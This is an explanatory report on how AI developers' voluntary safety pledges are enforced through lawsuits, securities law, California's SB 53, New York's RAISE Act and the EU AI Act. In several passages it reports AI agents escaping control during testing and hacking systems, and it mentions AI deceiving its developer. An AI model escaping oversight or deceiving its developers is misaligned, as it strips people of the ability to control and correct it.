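The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive deals with such promises more directly. Breaking a code of conduct can itself count as misleading consumers if the company has undertaken to follow the code and tells customers so. The commitment must be "firm" and "capable of being verified" rather than "aspirational", and the breach must be likely to affect a consumer's decision. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by a fixed date would probably count as firm. Nobody appears to have tried to use this rule against an AI developer.

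### The lawsuits of 2026

American states have their own consumer protection laws, and their attorneys general have been more active than the FTC. Private groups have also gone to court. In these four cases, plaintiffs use companies' statements about safety in different ways.

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff and defendant | Main claims | Part played by the companies' own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance | The state alleges that the company misrepresented its product |
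| By late September | A class action against OpenAI | Unauthorised access to computers | Small, since the claim concerns the Hugging Face hack itself |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business | Unlawful business practices | The plaintiffs treat executives' warnings about AI as true |
| 16 November | California against OpenAI | Unfair competition, public nuisance | The state calls the company's safety assurances misleading |

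None of the four appears to rest on a pledge to a government. Florida's suit was the first by any state against OpenAI and its chief executive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). The suit concerns harm to people who use ChatGPT, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation.

California's case is the closest to a suit over a broken promise. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state doesn't need a government pledge to make this case, but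 it could probably use one as further evidence of what the company had led people to believe.

The complaint also contains the kind of specific contradiction that a deception claim needs. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major lab had found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the hack, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

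California is seeking a court order, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each misled user counted as one, the total could be thousands of times larger.

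Companies can face legal claims over statements made outside their advertisements. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held that Nike could face claims over press releases and letters defending working conditions at its suppliers' factories, and Nike settled the following year. An AI company's reply to a critical journalist might be open to the same kind of claim.

The nonprofits' suit uses the same California statute for nearly the opposite purpose. The plaintiffs, who include the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argue that building AI systems that could cause catastrophes is itself unlawful. They don't accuse the companies of lying about the danger. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman, Amodei and Musk on the catastrophes that AI could cause, and comments, "Unfortunately, Defendants are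 not wrong." Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege five unlawful practices, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

Advocacy groups have sued large AI companies and want a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Such an order would go much further than making a company keep a promise. Unlike the attorney general, the plaintiffs are private parties, who can sue under this statute only if they have lost money or property themselves. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported in mid-November.

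Two of the plaintiffs' legal teams, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the firm Gerstein Harrow, also brought the class action over the Hugging Face hack. Duball reports that they argue OpenAI can't escape liability by pointing out that the agents acted on their own. If that argument succeeds, a company could be liable for such an incident whether or not it had promised to prevent one.

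### Investors' claims

Investors who lose money can sue a company for misleading them. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. Proving that a broken safety pledge caused a loss is especially hard. A model card that arrives three weeks late rarely moves a share price, so investors may have no loss to claim even when the breach is clear. A hack that contradicted the company's account of its controls would be a stronger basis for a suit.

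Vague wording also makes it harder to claim that a company misled investors. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out a claim that Hewlett-Packard had done so by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was breaking it. The court considered such codes inherently aspirational. A company would face much greater legal risk if it falsely stated that an independent auditor had tested its controls.

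Companies face a stricter standard when they first sell shares to the public, because investors can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company intended it. Companies therefore have a strong reason to disclose risks. Duball reports that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus, and the nonprofits quote the company as saying that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors who read those warnings would struggle to argue later that the company had promised them safety. No investor appears to have sued over a broken AI safety pledge.

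### How promises become duties

Deception law punishes a company for what it says, so a company can reduce its exposure by saying less, but a statute can require it to disclose information. When the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025, it found that major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The law therefore turns several common voluntary promises into legal duties.

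New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In Europe, the AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way of meeting them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act by other means.

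| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heavier duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, on similar tests | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with safety duties for those whose models pose systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) |
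| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Under the code, write one and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Report on each model | Publish it at or before release | Similar to California | Under the code, send it to the AI Office |
| Outside testing | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Similar to California | The code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions |
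| Security of model weights | Describe it in the framework | Similar to California | Maintain adequate cybersecurity |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
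| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

California's SB 53 removes several of the excuses that made the voluntary pledges hard to enforce. Google could argue that its 2023 promise set no date for the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, but SB 53 requires the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and a large developer must include its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The Seoul text lets a company withhold sensitive details without admitting that it has done so, whereas SB 53 requires it to describe what it cut and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

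By that standard, companies whose reports were only late under the pledges might in some cases now be breaking the law. The delays in reporting on Muse Spark and Grok 4.5, for example, would be violations if the models exceeded the computing threshold and the companies hadn't published the required information elsewhere by launch day.

SB 53 also covers models that only a company's own staff use. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. The law doesn't cover watermarks, bug bounties or research on bias, so it leaves those 2023 promises voluntary.

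The law's biggest gap is that the company still chooses its own thresholds. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A detailed framework also gives prosecutors more to enforce, so making promises enforceable can lead companies to promise less, as Anthropic's thin legal framework suggests.

California's penalty is also small. A developer can incur it by breaking its own framework, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $1 million in California (0.01% of revenue) and $300 million in Europe (3%).

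A regulator can also obtain enforceable promises from a company that wants something from it. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that allowed it to restructure. The memorandum gave OpenAI's nonprofit a year to add a director who didn't also sit on the for-profit company's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, according to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). The critics considered this the bare minimum, but the promise and its deadline were clear.

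### Has any 2026 release broken SB 53?

The Midas Project has more than once accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The first accusation, in February 2026, arose from the dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI maintained that the framework required them only for models with long-range autonomy, and said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

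OpenAI's reply has two weaknesses. First, the company explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), although the law allowed it to amend the framework itself. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Second, the report describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks". Doing such tasks isn't necessarily the same as long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had judged by proxy tests, but the description makes the distinction harder to rely on.

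SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so OpenAI would have to persuade a court that its reading was right, not just that it was sincere.

The second round of accusations, in September, is simpler. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI committed to rating each new model from tier one to tier three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). OpenAI instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which The Midas Project says has no category for loss of control.

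OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and said the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. It might also argue that it had assigned the tiers privately. That would answer the charge that it ignored its framework, but it would not meet the separate duty to publish a summary of each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results. On the published record, the allegation about the missing tiers is the stronger of the two, because anyone can check the reports for them, while the February dispute depends on how to read an unclear sentence and how to measure autonomy.

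California's attorney general could settle these questions but does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. In February the office declined to say whether it was investigating. When it sued OpenAI in November, it relied on the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

One reason may be that SB 53 is poorly suited to the Hugging Face hack, even though this was the first serious incident of the kind the law was meant to prevent. Loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Deceiving the developer can count without an injury, but only under certain conditions, including a material increase in catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, now regards the decision to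 narrow California's approach as a mistake.

### Should the pledges stay voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can make and change them quickly. Officials and companies agreed on the accord's December deadlines within about two months of the signing, and few legislatures could act that quickly. A company that isn't worried about lawsuits may also disclose more, because lawyers who vet a safety report tend to remove interesting details. A checklist can also create a lot of paperwork without making a model safer.

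Industry groups also argue that state laws may conflict, as the Business Software Alliance did in opposing two auditing bills that California enacted in September 2026. One sets criteria for recognising independent AI verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, allows only those on it to carry out audits needed for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Those rules could eventually provide a legal test of who may call themselves an auditor, which the accord lacks.

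The first argument against relying on pledges is that competition can push developers to abandon them. Competition was Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise to pause. A rule that binds every developer would remove that excuse, at least within one jurisdiction. Another problem is that the people checking whether companies keep their pledges have no right to see the evidence. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed the accord's auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, replied in effect that existing laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates objected that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

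In September 2026, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, and in November the Democrats won back control of Congress while stressing the need to regulate AI. These events don't guarantee a law, and President Trump still prefers that companies police themselves. Congress has also tried before to override state AI rules, so a federal law could replace California's duties with weaker ones.

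Other industries have tried voluntary programmes for much longer. American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in 1988, after the Bhopal disaster in India. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that Responsible Care members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. The early version had no outside checks or real penalties, so members could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. The trade association later made independent certification a condition of membership.

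European carmakers made a more precise promise in 1998, to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. Officials published figures every year that showed the industry falling behind, and the average in 2008 was still about 154 grams. The EU then set a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015, with fines, and the industry met it two years early, although the real improvement was smaller because the official tests understated emissions. Measurement alone didn't make the companies keep their promise, but it gave legislators a target and proof that the voluntary approach had failed.

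The American nuclear industry is the best case for self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the power companies founded an institute that sends experienced engineers into each plant, grades it and shares the results with the other companies' chief executives. Insurers use the grades in setting premiums. The companies had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, since another accident at any plant could have put them all out of business. They also faced a federal regulator that could shut a reactor down. The hacks of 2026 may have given AI developers a similar reason to cooperate, and the accord's auditors and regular meetings loosely resemble the institute's inspections. But the institute could inspect every plant and compare them by one standard, whereas each signatory of the accord hires its own auditor. American regulators also have no comparable general power to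 halt a dangerous model.
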